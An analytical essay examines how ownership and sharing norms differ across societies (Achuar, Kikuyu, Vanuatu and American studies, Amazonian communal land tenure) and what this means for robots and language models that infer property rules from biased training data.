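# Cultural differences in ownership and sharing norms, and what they mean for AI systems that learn property rules

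## What ownership is, and what a machine has to learn about it

Ownership is a relation between a person or group and a thing, in which the owner has rights over the thing that other people lack. Some form of it probably exists in every human society, and it governs much everyday behaviour, such as which cup a guest picks up, who may fell a tree, and what a neighbour has to return and when. Adults decide most of these matters without noticing, but machines now have to decide some of them too. Robots fetch and tidy people's belongings. Language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text) answer questions about what one person may do with another's things, and they increasingly control robots as well.

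Suppose a household robot is sweeping a garage when a visitor takes the owner's drill off its hook and leaves without asking anyone. The robot's camera records all of this, but the robot can't tell from the footage whether the visitor is a thief. He could also be a brother-in-law who has had free use of the garage for years, a neighbour in a village where people find it slightly insulting to be asked first, or one of four cousins who bought the drill together. Whether the robot should alert the owner, speak to the visitor or go on sweeping depends on which of these he is.

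### Possession, ownership and the bundle of rights

Possession is physical control of a thing. The visitor walking down the drive with the drill possesses it. Ownership is a claim that other people recognise, and it outlasts the loss of control: a library still owns the books it lends, and a stolen bicycle still belongs to its owner. Because a camera cannot detect such a claim, *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) treats ownership as a latent attribute that a robot has to infer from other evidence. Possession is often the best evidence. Sometimes it also creates ownership. Under the rule of first possession, whoever first takes hold of an unowned thing owns it. Psychologists have tested in several societies how far people accept this rule.

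The robot has to work out who owns the drill, which may be one person, a couple, a whole family or nobody. It also has to work out what the owner may refuse, because the visitor's silence means one thing if the owner can say no to any request and another if saying no would disgrace the owner. Finally, it has to learn how the drill changes hands, whether by sale, gift or inheritance, for an afternoon as a loan, or perhaps by sitting in the neighbour's shed for so many years that nobody expects it back.

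Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights, which different people can hold at the same time. The right of use lets a person drill holes with a drill, and the right of exclusion lets them stop others from using it. The right of management lets them decide who uses it, when and on what terms, and the right of transfer lets them sell it, give it away or leave it to a daughter. In a rented flat, for example, the tenant lives there and can keep strangers out, an agent chooses the plumber, and only the landlord can sell. *Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which compares language models' ownership judgments with people's, starts from a similar list of use, control and transfer. The bundle can also include duties, such as paying for the damage when one's shed falls on a neighbour's fence.

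Legal theorists disagree about whether any single right is essential to ownership. Some hold that the right to exclude others is the core, so a person who can keep nobody out owns nothing. Others see ownership as a bundle of rights in which no particular right or combination is essential. Someone who cannot refuse a request for his possessions is barely an owner on the exclusion view, but on the bundle view he is an owner who lacks one of the usual rights. The bundle view is more useful for comparing societies because it lets an observer record who holds which right without first deciding whether the arrangement counts as property.

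### How robots learn whose things are whose

A *property model* is any learned system that predicts who owns a thing and what others may do with it, whether it is a module in a robot or the judgments of a language model. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) describe an early one in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, and say that nobody had applied norm learning to ownership before. Their system stores the probability that each person owns each object. The probabilities for one object may add up to more than one, which allows for joint owners. The system also stores permissions for particular objects, and general rules such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", meaning that the robot may not throw away anything that anyone owns. If somebody stops the robot from touching a mug by saying "Don't, that's Casey's!", the system gets a claim that Casey owns the mug, a ban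 on touching it, and evidence for a general rule. To generalise from single bans, the system starts with an empty rule and adds conditions until the rule covers the forbidden cases and as few of the permitted ones as possible.

The system can also reason backwards, from a ban to an owner, by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{owned}\mid\text{forbidden})=\frac{P(\text{forbidden}\mid\text{owned})\;P(\text{owned})}{P(\text{forbidden})}$$

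Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a wallet belongs to the only person present, and the robot's one rule is that owned things may not go in the bin. If the person forbids the robot to bin the wallet, the probability that it is owned rises to 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. But if the wallet is red and the robot also has a rule against binning anything red, the person would forbid it whether or not the wallet was owned, so the probability stays at 1 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. What a robot concludes from an objection therefore depends on the rules it already holds, and a robot with the wrong rules for a household would also get the owners wrong.

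Tan and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people. They also filmed a demonstration on a Baxter robot. In the simulation, the program's rules were right 99.5 percent of the time when it knew the owners and received the permissions for every block. With permissions for a quarter of the blocks, its rules were right 78.7 percent of the time, compared with 58.3 percent for a program that allows everything. The researchers wrote the rules that the program had to recover, so the simulated data did not draw on any society's property norms. The rules govern only the robot's own actions, and the researchers left borrowing to future work, so the system would have no rule to apply to the visitor in the garage.

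The systems of 2026 have a narrower goal, naming the owner, but work in much messier surroundings. In *COOL*, Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026) built a robot that moves around a building and logs who did what with which object, where and when. When a user sends it to find a certain person's backpack, a language model uses the log to assign the backpack to a person or label it shared or unknown. Repeated direct use by the same person counts far more than standing near the object. The model is instructed to answer "shared" if the evidence is spread over several people. The team, at Kiel University in Germany, tried the robot in one office with 10 people and 20 objects over 10 hours. They also ran the software on three hours of sitcom footage, where it answered about 84 percent of 30 ownership questions correctly. They acknowledge that borrowed things remain difficult. This is a serious limitation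 because the method in effect treats habitual use as the sign of ownership, so a neighbour who borrows the drill every weekend would look like its owner.

A robot can also ask people who owns an object. In the system of Hashimoto and colleagues, a language model uses each family member's role and occupation, along with a history of who has used the object, to score each member from 0 to 1 as a possible owner. The researchers then apply a statistical method called conformal prediction. They take objects whose owners they know, measure how far the best-scoring true owner fell short of 1, and pick a cut-off that covers at least 80 percent of those shortfalls. If the cut-off is 0.3, everyone who scores 0.7 or more for a new object stays on the list of possible owners, and the robot asks the family about objects that remain doubtful. The 80 percent guarantee holds only while new objects resemble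 the old ones. Hashimoto and colleagues say it applies to the whole set of owners, but because the calibration uses only the best-scoring owner, it guarantees only that the list will include at least one owner of a jointly owned object at that rate.

The system's accuracy depends heavily on asking questions. It named the exact set of owners for 98.8 percent of objects when it could ask, but only 57.4 percent when it could not, about the same as a crude rule that gives each object to its last user (58.8 percent). It needed an average of 28 questions for a home of 34 objects, so a family would spend its first days with such a robot answering questions about nearly everything they own.

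Hashimoto and colleagues, who work in Japan, simulated that home, with a father named Bob who works in an office, a mother named Mary who keeps house and a schoolboy named Tom. They assigned the owners by hand. The household routines came from a dataset that *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (2022) introduced. Its makers composed fictional households from the daily schedules of 21 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and from action scripts by 23 participants. Their appendix on data collection gives the workers' ages and sexes but not their countries.

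*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026, most of them at Tongji University in Shanghai) has a robot ask its questions during the user's daily activities. The user wears smart glasses, and while she pours coffee the robot may ask whose mug it is and what she usually drinks from it. Of 18 participants in a simulated home, 11 preferred this to being questioned afterwards or having to volunteer the information.

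All three systems output the names of one or more owners. They do not learn what an owner may refuse or what someone must do to borrow from her. A robot that has to act on these questions will probably rely on its built-in language model for the answers.

### How language models absorb them

A language model learns property norms in two stages, usually without anyone setting out to teach them. First it learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, including stories, court reports, advice columns and forum quarrels in which people take things, lend them and demand them back. A model that predicts well what follows "he took her drill without asking" has picked up something about how the writers judge taking it. In the second stage, people rate the model's answers and the developers adjust it towards the answers that people preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions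 with human feedback* (2022), the paper on ChatGPT's direct predecessor InstructGPT, had annotators score each answer from 1 to 7 and then rank all the answers to the same prompt. Probably few of these rankings concerned borrowed tools, but an annotator who prefers one piece of advice about a quarrel between neighbours passes on a view of what neighbours owe each other, even if she has never put it into words.

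It is therefore useful to know who the annotators are, but the record is patchy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), OpenAI hired 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, and ChatGPT users in 193 countries could later send feedback. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), surveyed its annotators and found them varied but "more likely to be White and American" (21 people answered). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human ratings, breaks its annotators down by country and task. Canada supplied 10.8 percent of those who judged general questions and India 2.8 percent, while China, Kenya and Nigeria supplied none. China's share was 12.9 percent in the multilingual part, and India's was 19.9 percent in the coding part. So some annotators are non-Western, but they did much of their work on code and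 on prompts in languages other than English.

One deliberate exception is *CARE* (2025), for which native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese wrote questions and answers meant to improve models' cultural awareness. These writers were international students and, among the Japanese, five workers who had lived abroad, so they may judge a case such as a borrowed drill differently from their grandparents. There is also some doubt about what ratings measure, wherever the raters live. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often give answers without having a settled view. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

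### The argument in four premises

The worry about property models and cultural difference comes down to an argument with four premises.

1. Societies differ over who owns things and over what owners owe to other people.
2. The data that train property models come mostly from a few Western societies.
3. A property model with such training applies those societies' norms elsewhere, even when someone tells it where it is.
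4. Doing so wrongs the people there.

If all four are true, one property model sold around the world will wrong a great many people, and better cameras will not help.

The differences in premise 1 matter here only if they change the judgments a machine makes. Two peoples might give quite different reasons for respecting property and still agree that the visitor should have asked, so a robot could use the same rule with both.

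Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2 alone, which concerns where the data came from. American and European writers have described many other ways of holding property in ethnographies, novels and land cases, and a model may have learned these without applying them unprompted. That is why premise 3 includes the words "even when someone tells it where it is". If a model gives an American answer by default but the right local answer once it is told the place, a line in its instructions saying where it is fixes most of the problem. A model that still gives the American answer after being told is a much worse problem.

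Premise 4 is a moral claim, so no benchmark can establish it. Not every mistake about property wrongs someone. A robot that asks one needless question about a drill is a nuisance, but one that reports a neighbour to the police for a customary loan harms both the neighbour and the owner, who must go on living next door. The opposite mistake, letting a thief take something as if he were a cousin borrowing it, wrongs only the owner. If the visitor and the owner grew up with different rules, somebody has to decide whose rules the robot should follow before anyone can call its judgment mistaken.

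## Who is judged to own a thing: experiments across societies

Psychologists have mostly tested the part of the first premise that concerns who owns a thing, and most use a similar method. They show or describe two people who want the same object, each with some claim to it, and ask a third person whose it is. For example, one claimant may have picked the object up first, while the other worked harder to get it. If people in two societies favour different claimants, the societies weigh these claims differently.

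Few researchers have run such experiments outside rich countries. *Contested Universals* (Espinoza, 2023), an anthropology dissertation, tabulates a selection of earlier experiments on two grounds for owning an object, having it first and putting effort into it. Of the 26 entries, 18 cover only people in the United States, Canada, Britain or the Netherlands. A Canadian three-year-old who gives a toy to whoever held it first may be following an inborn rule or one she learned from often hearing "he had it first." Researchers can separate these explanations only by testing children who grow up around different rules.

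### Two dolls and a toy

Rochat, Robbins and colleagues (2014), in *Ownership reasoning in children across cultures*, tested 176 children aged three and five from seven groups. Two groups attended daycares in Atlanta, one private and one public, and a third attended a daycare run by the Communist Party in Shanghai. In Brazil, one group attended a private daycare in Rio de Janeiro, another came from a Rio slum, and a third fended for themselves on the streets of Recife. The last group lived in a village of about 1,000 people on a small island in Vanuatu.

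Each child watched an experimenter act out quarrels between two identical dolls over a toy. In some stories, one doll had a claim because it had spent all day building and painting the toy, because it could see the toy from its bed every morning, or because it was poor and had no toys while the other doll had plenty. In the first-contact story, one doll spotted the toy from a distance and called out, but the other stood closer and grabbed it. In a neutral story, both dolls found the toy at the same moment. The experimenter then asked whose toy it was, who should have it, and whether the child could hand it over. The child could also choose both dolls or neither.

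| Claim to the toy | Doll with the claim | Children who named that doll as owner |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | built the toy | 83.6% |
| Familiarity | saw it every morning | 75.8% |
| Equity | had no toys | 66.0% |
| First contact | grabbed it first | 47.6% |
| None (neutral story) | sat on the child's left | 53.4% |

The children agreed most about the builder. Among the five-year-olds, between 79 percent (in Vanuatu) and 100 percent (at the private daycare in Rio) named the builder as owner. Each of the seven groups had only 9 to 17 five-year-olds, so in three of them this preference fell just short of statistical significance. Most groups of three-year-olds chose more or less at random. Only the five-year-olds at the private daycare in Atlanta and those in Shanghai tended to favour the poor doll, and the Shanghai result was marginal.

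Rochat and colleagues had expected first contact to be the most universal claim, because taking hold of a thing is easy to see and even hermit crabs seem to follow a similar rule, but the children split about evenly everywhere. The researchers suspect that their script caused this, and they are probably right, because one doll saw the toy first and the other touched it first, so each had been first at something. They are also cautious about the high figure for creation. A doll that builds a toy also handles it before anyone else and knows it well, so the children may have been responding to creation, first contact and familiarity together.

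In a second round, the toy could be separated into two equal halves, so a child could settle the quarrel by sharing. The researchers expected the children in Vanuatu, who live in a small, egalitarian village, to do this more than the others. They hardly ever did (3.4 percent), whereas 42 percent of the children in Shanghai split a toy at least once. Villagers explained that a child there would not dare to break something an adult had handed him. Without that explanation, a researcher or a robot learning from demonstrations could easily have concluded that the villagers dislike sharing.

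In a 2014 experiment by Kanngiesser, Itakura and Hood, preschoolers in both Japan and Britain also favoured the maker of a thing, transferring ownership from the person who had supplied the materials to the person who had made something new from them (cited in Kanngiesser, Rossano and Tomasello, 2015, *Late emergence of the first possession heuristic*). Both are rich industrial countries, so this result widens the evidence less than the Vanuatu result does.

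### First possession in Kenya and Germany

Kanngiesser and colleagues then tested first possession on its own, among children who own very little. They recruited 112 Kikuyu children aged five to nine at two rural schools near Mount Kenya, and 24 five-year-olds at a kindergarten in Leipzig. The rural Kikuyu live in a small-scale society, a community of foragers, herders or small farmers who deal mostly with people they know. Families own plots of land, but the children share clothes with their siblings, and any toys they have are usually home-made, such as a ball of rags.

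Each child watched six silent videos of two young women from the child's own society. One woman played with a ball or a necklace and passed it to the other, who also played with it and then laid it on the ground between them. The child then pointed to the woman they thought owned it. The researchers counted a child as using a first-possession strategy if the child chose the first woman in at least five of the six videos. Among the Kikuyu, 14 percent of five-year-olds and 50 percent of nine-year-olds used this strategy, compared with 54 percent of the German five-year-olds. Sixty percent of the youngest Kikuyu children followed no consistent rule.

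Five months later, 20 of these children watched the videos again and had to point to the woman who had the ball first. They were right 81 percent of the time. So the five-year-olds knew who had the ball first but did not take this as a reason to call her the owner.

The difference between the two countries is less certain than it looks from the percentages. German five-year-olds chose the first woman more often than Kikuyu five-year-olds did, and the difference just reached significance (p = 0.046). But when the researchers tested nationality together with the object's starting position and the way the women passed it, the three factors together did not significantly improve the predictions (p = 0.37). Even the German children were only marginally above chance. This may be partly because of the films, since a woman who hands over a necklace could be lending it or giving it away. About a fifth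 of the children in each country consistently chose the woman who had it last.

Kanngiesser and colleagues take the late appearance of the rule in Kenya as evidence against an early-emerging inborn bias. They stress the children's surroundings but can only speculate about which feature causes the delay. Having few things of their own is an obvious possible cause, but the experiment did not test it. Half of the Kikuyu nine-year-olds did use the rule, so the two societies may differ more in the age at which children learn the first-possession rule than in whether adults accept it, though the researchers tested no adults.

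### Game and land in Ecuador and the United States

Espinoza and the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett compared Achuar and American adults. The Achuar, an Indigenous people of the Ecuadorian Amazon, recognise individual ownership of many things. They also expect a hunter to share his meat widely, and they treat a plot of land as a household's own only while the household uses it. In the summer of 2018, Espinoza interviewed 35 adults (19 men and 16 women) in one Achuar village. The American group was 1,935 adults on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

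Both groups judged the same stories about two men, who have the Achuar names Kunampi and Nanki in the Spanish version and the names John and William in the English one. In the stories about game, people have seen a small wounded animal near the village. Kunampi searches for it all day. At sunset, Nanki notices the animal a short distance away and takes it. These stories differ in how hard Nanki tried. He has just gone out to look for the animal, is keeping an eye out on his way back from fetching water, or simply comes across it. In all of them, Nanki gets the animal first and Kunampi has put in more effort.

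In the stories about land, Kunampi has walked for days looking for a place to build a house. He finds a good spot on a hill above a stream, takes off his backpack, puts down his machete and falls asleep. Nanki comes past, does not notice him, and decides to build his own house there. Here Kunampi is the first possessor. Espinoza also varied whether the land was communal and whether Nanki had searched for days too, but neither change clearly affected who people thought owned the land.

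After each story, the respondents said which man owned the thing, which deserved it and which was entitled to it. When the thing was game, they also said who should get the credit for finding it. The table gives the estimated probability that a respondent named the first possessor, with a range where the versions of a story differed.

| Question | Game, Americans | Game, Achuar | Land, Americans | Land, Achuar |
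|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | 0.92 | 0.63–0.66 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Who deserves it? | 0.82–0.84 | 0.59–0.62 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.55–0.63 |
| Who is entitled to it? | 0.88–0.89 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.40–0.48 |
| Who deserves the credit? | 0.92–0.93 | 0.37–0.40 | not asked | not asked |

Most people in both societies said that the man who took the animal owned it, though the majority was much smaller among the Achuar. The two societies disagreed about the land. About four in five Americans said it belonged to Kunampi, who got there first, while most Achuar said it belonged to Nanki, who meant to build on it. A machine that follows a rule of first possession would therefore agree with most Achuar about the animal but not about the land.

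Only a few of the Achuar, all men, explained their answers. Of the eight who explained their answers about game, six said that Nanki was first or had it first. The six who explained their answers about land generally cited the house, and one said that Nanki "altered the land first". These men reasoned from first possession when judging game but from use when judging land.

The answers about credit are harder to interpret. Espinoza suggests that the Achuar may withhold credit from a successful hunter to avoid inflating his ego. But the question allowed only two answers, so anyone who denied credit to Nanki, the finder, gave it to Kunampi, who had searched all day. A simpler reading is that many Achuar thought Kunampi had earned the credit even though Nanki got the meat.

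The exact figures also depend on the statistical model. When Espinoza analysed the ownership question about game on its own, the Achuar estimates for the three versions ranged from 0.59 to 0.73. For two of the versions, the 90 percent interval included 0.5, so the village may have been evenly divided on them. In a model that combined game and land, the Achuar estimates were 0.58 for game and 0.45 for land. The gap between the Achuar and the Americans was large in every model, but the Achuar majorities were slim.

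The gap also warrants caution. The Achuar heard all 12 stories in Spanish rather than their own language, in interviews that usually took 60 to 90 minutes, and most of them could not read or write. Each American read four stories online, all from one of three sets (game, land, or a pilot set about artefacts that the analysis leaves out), so only the Achuar could compare the meat with the hill. The 35 Achuar participants also all came from one village, which makes them weak evidence about the Achuar as a whole and weaker evidence about small-scale societies in general.

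The original game stories did not specify whether Kunampi also saw the animal, so Espinoza had a further 344 Americans read versions in which both men notice it at the same moment. They chose the first possessor slightly less often than readers of the original stories did, but still by a very large majority.

A more basic flaw is that the land stories always set first arrival against house-building, so they cannot show how the Achuar would judge if Nanki had merely sat down on the same hill. The stories also end before anyone builds, so, as Espinoza notes, respondents had to infer that Nanki built first. The Achuar who gave reasons generally did infer this, and one added that Kunampi was lazy. The Americans gave no reasons, and they may have pictured two men with the same plan, one of whom got there first. If so, they were judging a different dispute. Nobody in either group could answer that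 the hill belonged to the community, even when the story placed it on communal land. The dissertation lists the chapter as a paper under review in 2023, so it had not yet completed peer review.

### Are any of these intuitions universal?

Many psychologists who look for universals hold that people have a *naive theory* of ownership, a view that Nancekivell, Friedman and Gelman set out in 2019 and Espinoza summarises. On this view, people everywhere develop a basic understanding of what ownership is, who can own things and what owners may do, much as they develop an untaught understanding of how physical objects behave. Culture and experience then shape the details. Rules of thumb such as first possession belong to the part that may be universal.

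Boyer (2022), in *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, objects that a mental theory of ownership assumes the ideas of possession and ownership that it should explain. He also objects to the view that people simply absorb the norms of their society, which he calls ad hoc. His own "minimalist" model has two mental systems. One handles competition for resources, which humans share with many other species, and the other handles cooperation that benefits both sides, as in sharing and trade. Both respond to cues in the situation, and together they produce the intuition that a thing is hers or isn't mine. Boyer also applies the model to disputed cases such as squatting and Indigenous land rights. If he is right, people with the same mental systems could still disagree about who owns a hill because they encounter different cues.

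The ethnographic objection is that the search for a universal rule starts from the wrong examples. Anthropologists have recorded many ways to acquire things, and first possession often plays a small part in them. In parts of West Africa, Espinoza reports, first settlers do have a claim to the land, but it belongs to their lineage, and other rules determine which member may use which plot. Children in Atlanta or Leipzig grow up where nearly everything has a single owner, so they might be unusually ready to look for one and to pick whoever came first.

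The experiments do not settle this dispute. The agreement about the builder of the toy fits a naive theory, at least for that one rule. The Kikuyu results are evidence against a rule of first possession that appears early in every child, but not against Boyer's model, which does not depend on any particular rule. The Achuar judgment about land is what the ethnographers would have expected.

One way to reconcile the three views is to suppose that people everywhere respond to the same cues, such as who had a thing first, who worked for it and who uses it, but give them different weights. The Achuar study allows a rough check. Let *p* be the probability that a respondent names the first possessor as owner. Suppose that the log-odds of this answer equal the pull of first possession, which depends on the society, minus the pull of the rival's claim, which depends on the story but is the same in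 both societies:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=f_{\text{society}}-r_{\text{story}}$$

For the Americans, *p* is about 0.92 for game and 0.81 for land, which gives log-odds of 2.44 and 1.45. For the Achuar, *p* is about 0.65 for game and 0.38 for land, which gives log-odds of 0.62 and −0.49. Moving from the game story to the land story lowers the log-odds by nearly the same amount in both societies, 0.99 among the Americans and 1.11 among the Achuar. The Americans favor first possession more strongly in both stories, with log-odds higher by 1.82 for game and 1.94 for land. Espinoza's combined model, which covers three of the questions, also gives no clear sign that the change from game to land affected the two societies differently.

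If this is right, the Americans do respond to the prospect of a house, but they give so much weight to arriving first that the house seldom changes their answer. Espinoza cites other Western evidence that fits this account. In a Dutch study, most children aged nine to twelve gave land to whoever arrived first, and in a follow-up, first arrivals who worked the land had a stronger claim than those who did not. Espinoza also traces the American answers partly to the Homestead Act of 1862, which gave settlers land on a principle of first possession and ignored the Indigenous people already there. But the Act also required settlers to improve the land, so American law has not treated arrival alone as enough either.

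Careless or confused answers would not easily produce this pattern. If the Achuar had misunderstood the Spanish or grown tired of the interview, their answers would have been closer to an even split, but when asked about land, most of them chose the other man.

Still, the check is weak. The equation has three adjustable quantities and four figures to match, so it could have failed in only one way, and half of those figures rest on 35 people. The idea of different weights will also fit almost anything if researchers can choose a new weight for each society after seeing its answers. It becomes a real theory only when someone can predict the weights, for instance from how people hold land.

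Different weights also don't account for the ethnographers' deeper point that "owner" may not mean the same thing in both places. An American who owns a steak may eat it alone. An Achuar hunter owns his meat too, but according to Espinoza his neighbours would find it odd if he kept others from it. The two could agree in every experiment about who the owner is and still disagree about most of what ownership entails.

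### Disagreement within one society

People in the same society can disagree about who owns a thing, even in simple cases. In *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases*, American adults judged hypothetical events in which an object might or might not have changed owners. For some events their answers differed widely, and they overestimated how many other people agreed with them. Some went mainly by what the parties intended, and others by who physically possessed the object. These intuitions also predicted whether they thought it acceptable for someone to use, alter or destroy the object, even when the question did not mention ownership.

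Blazsek and Heintz (2025), in *Is Mind-Reading Involved in Ownership Judgments?*, looked more closely at intentions. By mind-reading they mean the ordinary ability to infer what other people intend, believe and know. In their first experiment, 307 adults, most of them in Britain or elsewhere in Europe, each read one of three short stories. In one, Hans takes a newspaper that another passenger has been reading on a train. Some participants learned that the passenger had got off and left the paper on the seat, and others that the passenger had only got up and had left everything behind, including the paper. In another, Sarah takes strawberries from a bowl in an office kitchen. The bowl stands either in the middle of the table by the salt and pepper or at the side next to somebody's phone.

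These small clues changed the judgments a great deal. When the clues suggested that the first holder had finished with the thing, 16 percent of participants called it wrong to take it, compared with 70 percent when the clues suggested that the first holder still wanted it. The share who said that the taker now owned it was 70 percent in the first case and 38 percent in the second.

That last figure is surprisingly high. More than a third of participants assigned ownership to someone who had taken a thing its holder apparently meant to keep. The materials may partly explain this, since the third story concerned a book in another customer's shopping basket, and the book presumably still belonged to the shop. Some participants may also have read "who owns it now?" as "who has it now?". After a second experiment, Blazsek and Heintz suggest that people sometimes use "own" merely to say who has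 control.

In that second experiment, 310 adults read stories in which the thing was free to take but the taker did not always know it. For example, a note saying "Enjoy!" lay on the strawberries, or the cleaners had already thrown the note away. When the taker did not know he had permission, 31 percent of participants thought taking the thing was wrong, compared with 11 percent when he did. Sixty percent said the taker now owned the thing when he did not know he had permission, and 67 percent when he did, a difference that could be due to chance. This result suggests that a taker's beliefs affect how much people blame him but have little effect on who they think owns the thing. It therefore does not support the conclusion Blazsek and Heintz draw from their experiments as a whole, that ownership judgments vary with what people believe.

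Rochat and colleagues had already looked for a link between understanding other people's minds and judging ownership in their seven groups of children. They gave each child a standard test of whether the child understood that another person can hold a false belief. About 73 percent of the five-year-olds and 25 percent of the three-year-olds passed, but passing was unrelated to the children's answers about the dolls at either age. This does not contradict the first experiment with the newspaper and the strawberries, because a child could judge the dolls' claims from what each doll had done, seen or lacked, without working out what either doll intended.

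A robot that sees a visitor leave with a drill has to answer the same two questions, whether the visitor did anything wrong and who owns the drill. The visitor's beliefs may settle the first question, but probably not the second.

Disagreement of this kind also limits how much a property model gains from being given its location. A model that always predicted the majority answer of the local society would misjudge about 35 percent of the Achuar villagers on the ownership of game and 38 percent on land. Among the Americans, it would misjudge 8 percent and 19 percent. A model that has learned mainly from Americans may therefore learn both a preference for first possession and an assumption that such questions have obvious answers. It may then answer confidently even when more than a third of a village disagrees with the majority.

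## Property held by groups, and property that lasts only while it is used

The people who judged the quarrel over the hill had to give it to one of two men. An Achuar villager deciding who owns a real hill could also answer that it belongs to the community, and that a household may use it for as long as the household lives there. Societies can therefore also differ over what kind of owner a thing may have and when ownership ends.

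### What makes property communal

Communal property belongs to a group, and people have rights in it because they are members. A pasture is communal if any household in the village may graze animals on it and households from elsewhere may not. People usually join such a group by birth, marriage or settlement, and they often lose their rights if they move away.

This kind of group ownership is easy to confuse with three other arrangements. Under open access, a thing has no owner and nobody may keep anyone else out, as with most fish on the high seas. State property belongs to a government, whose officials decide who uses it. Joint ownership divides a thing among named individuals, such as the four cousins who bought the drill together. Each of them has a share, and another cousin born next year gets nothing. A child born into a landholding village, by contrast, normally grows up with the same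 rights as everyone else.

Communal property and open access can exist in the same forest, because a community may keep outsiders off its land and still let its own members hunt there as they please. Lu (2001), in *The Common Property Regime of the Huaorani Indians of Ecuador*, describes a long-standing communal system that depends on secure land, small groups of relatives, mutual trust and rules of behaviour. By contrast, *Natural resources in indigenous peoples' land in Amazonia*, a study of a Kichwa community in Ecuador, found that people harvested many resources under conditions close to open access.

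Ecuador's government made a serious mistake of this kind. Between 1964 and 1994, its land reform agency handed out about 1.8 million hectares in the Amazonian provinces in 40-hectare plots, according to Mongabay's *The creation of settlements in the Ecuadorian Amazon* (2024). The University of British Columbia's wiki reports that the agency treated the land of the Shuar, close relatives of the Achuar, as state property because hardly anyone there had a title, and that it favoured settlers when granting titles. A wiki is weak evidence, but this account fits Espinoza's observation that Indigenous communities have sought collective titles to keep settlers out.

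### Five rights in a piece of land

The usual list of rights (use, exclusion, management and transfer) is a little too coarse for land that a group holds. In 1992 the political scientists Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom proposed five rights, splitting use in two. *Access* is the right to enter, and *withdrawal* is the right to remove things such as fish, firewood or crops. *Management* is the right to decide how people use the resource and to improve it, such as by draining a field. *Exclusion* is the right to decide who has access. *Alienation* is the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion.

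| Right | Achuar garden plot | Land of a first-comer lineage in West Africa | Privately titled field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The household and its guests | Members of the lineage | The owner and anyone the owner admits |
| Withdrawal | The household, while it tends the plot | The member who farms the plot | The owner or a tenant |
| Management | The household, while it tends the plot | The farmer chooses crops; the lineage allots plots | The owner, within the law |
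| Exclusion | The household against other villagers; the community against outsiders | The lineage | The owner |
| Alienation | No household | No member acting alone | The owner |

The West African column shows a common pattern, but the details vary from place to place. Espinoza notes that kinship, need and fairness often determine who farms where within the lineage. A robot that knew only the rule of first possession could identify the right lineage and still turn away a member who is entitled to farm the plot.

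*Common Property among Indigenous Peoples of the Ecuadorian Amazon* (2006) found that property rights differed greatly from one resource to another within the same community. A single answer to "who owns the land here?" may therefore be wrong for the garden, the river or the hunting ground. The paper's review of earlier research suggests that Indigenous institutions are effective at reserving access to resources, and the right to take them, for members, but less effective at managing how members use them.

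### How an Achuar plot returns to the community

Under use-based ownership, a holder owns something only while using or maintaining it, and then the thing returns to the group. Espinoza explains that an association of Achuar communities holds the legal title to Achuar land. No legal boundaries separate a household's land from the rest, or even one village's land from another's, so people have to agree on boundaries among themselves and sometimes renegotiate them.

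A household gets a plot when the community recognises its claim, and then builds a house or clears a garden there. Nobody gains a right to land merely by seeing it or setting foot on it, which probably explains why most Achuar respondents gave the hill to the man who meant to build. The plot belongs to the family as long as they live on it and look after it. Families can hold hunting territories on similar terms and keep others out.

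The house plot traditionally goes back to the community if the family moves away or the head of the household dies. A garden generally goes back too once its holders stop tending it. Another household can then take up the land without buying it, receiving it as a gift or stealing it.

Western law has a weak equivalent in adverse possession, by which someone who openly occupies another person's land for long enough can become its owner. But the titled owner loses the land only after someone else has occupied it for years, and can normally still sell a field that is just standing empty. Espinoza mentions historical reports of Indigenous Americans who freely let European settlers build, graze and plant under local norms of use, and who were puzzled by the idea of a deed that permanently excluded others.

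### Abandoned, resting or held by a group

A rule that ties ownership to use works only if people agree on what counts as use. Many Amazonian farmers clear and burn a patch of forest, grow crops on it for one to three years, and then leave it to the trees for 15 to 25 years so that the soil recovers. With two years of crops and 20 of rest, the share of time under crops is

$$\frac{2}{2+20}\approx 0.09$$

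A drone flying over this plot on a random day would find no crops about ten times out of eleven. The farmer may still be picking fruit there, and she is preparing the next harvest by leaving the trees alone.

*Local Institutions Mediate Effects of Land Scarcity in Indigenous Territories in Amazonia* (Araujo Raurau and Coomes, 2026) examines two communities in Peru that are short of land. Both have communal titles, and by custom a household that clears and tends a plot has a lasting right to it. In one community, called Solidaridad in the paper, people get most of their land from relatives. In the other, Tamboruna, they mostly claim new forest, and one generation rushed to claim it before it ran out. Households that formed 21 to 30 years ago hold 10.5 hectares on average, while those formed in the last ten years hold 1.5.

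Some of the younger families in Tamboruna have started clearing their elders' resting plots without asking. Of the households surveyed there, 27 percent reported that others had cleared part of their resting land, and 17 percent had lost such land completely. The younger people call the elders stingy for holding land they don't farm, and argue that the right to a resting plot should lapse, either after ten years or, as some prefer, when the fruit trees decline at around 15 years or more. The elders answer that a plot belongs to whoever cut down the original forest. One 78-year-old man calls himself the *dueño* (owner) and considers the younger generation lazy.

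Suppose a robot finds a plot in Tamboruna that has rested for 12 years. The plot has gone back to the community under the ten-year rule, but probably not under the fruit-tree rule, and under the elders' rule resting alone never returns a plot to the community. Perfect records of who cleared it and when wouldn't help, because the villagers disagree about the rule. The robot couldn't rely on the authorities either, because some leaders claim not to know about well-known cases, and others cite an assembly agreement that the community never wrote into its statute.

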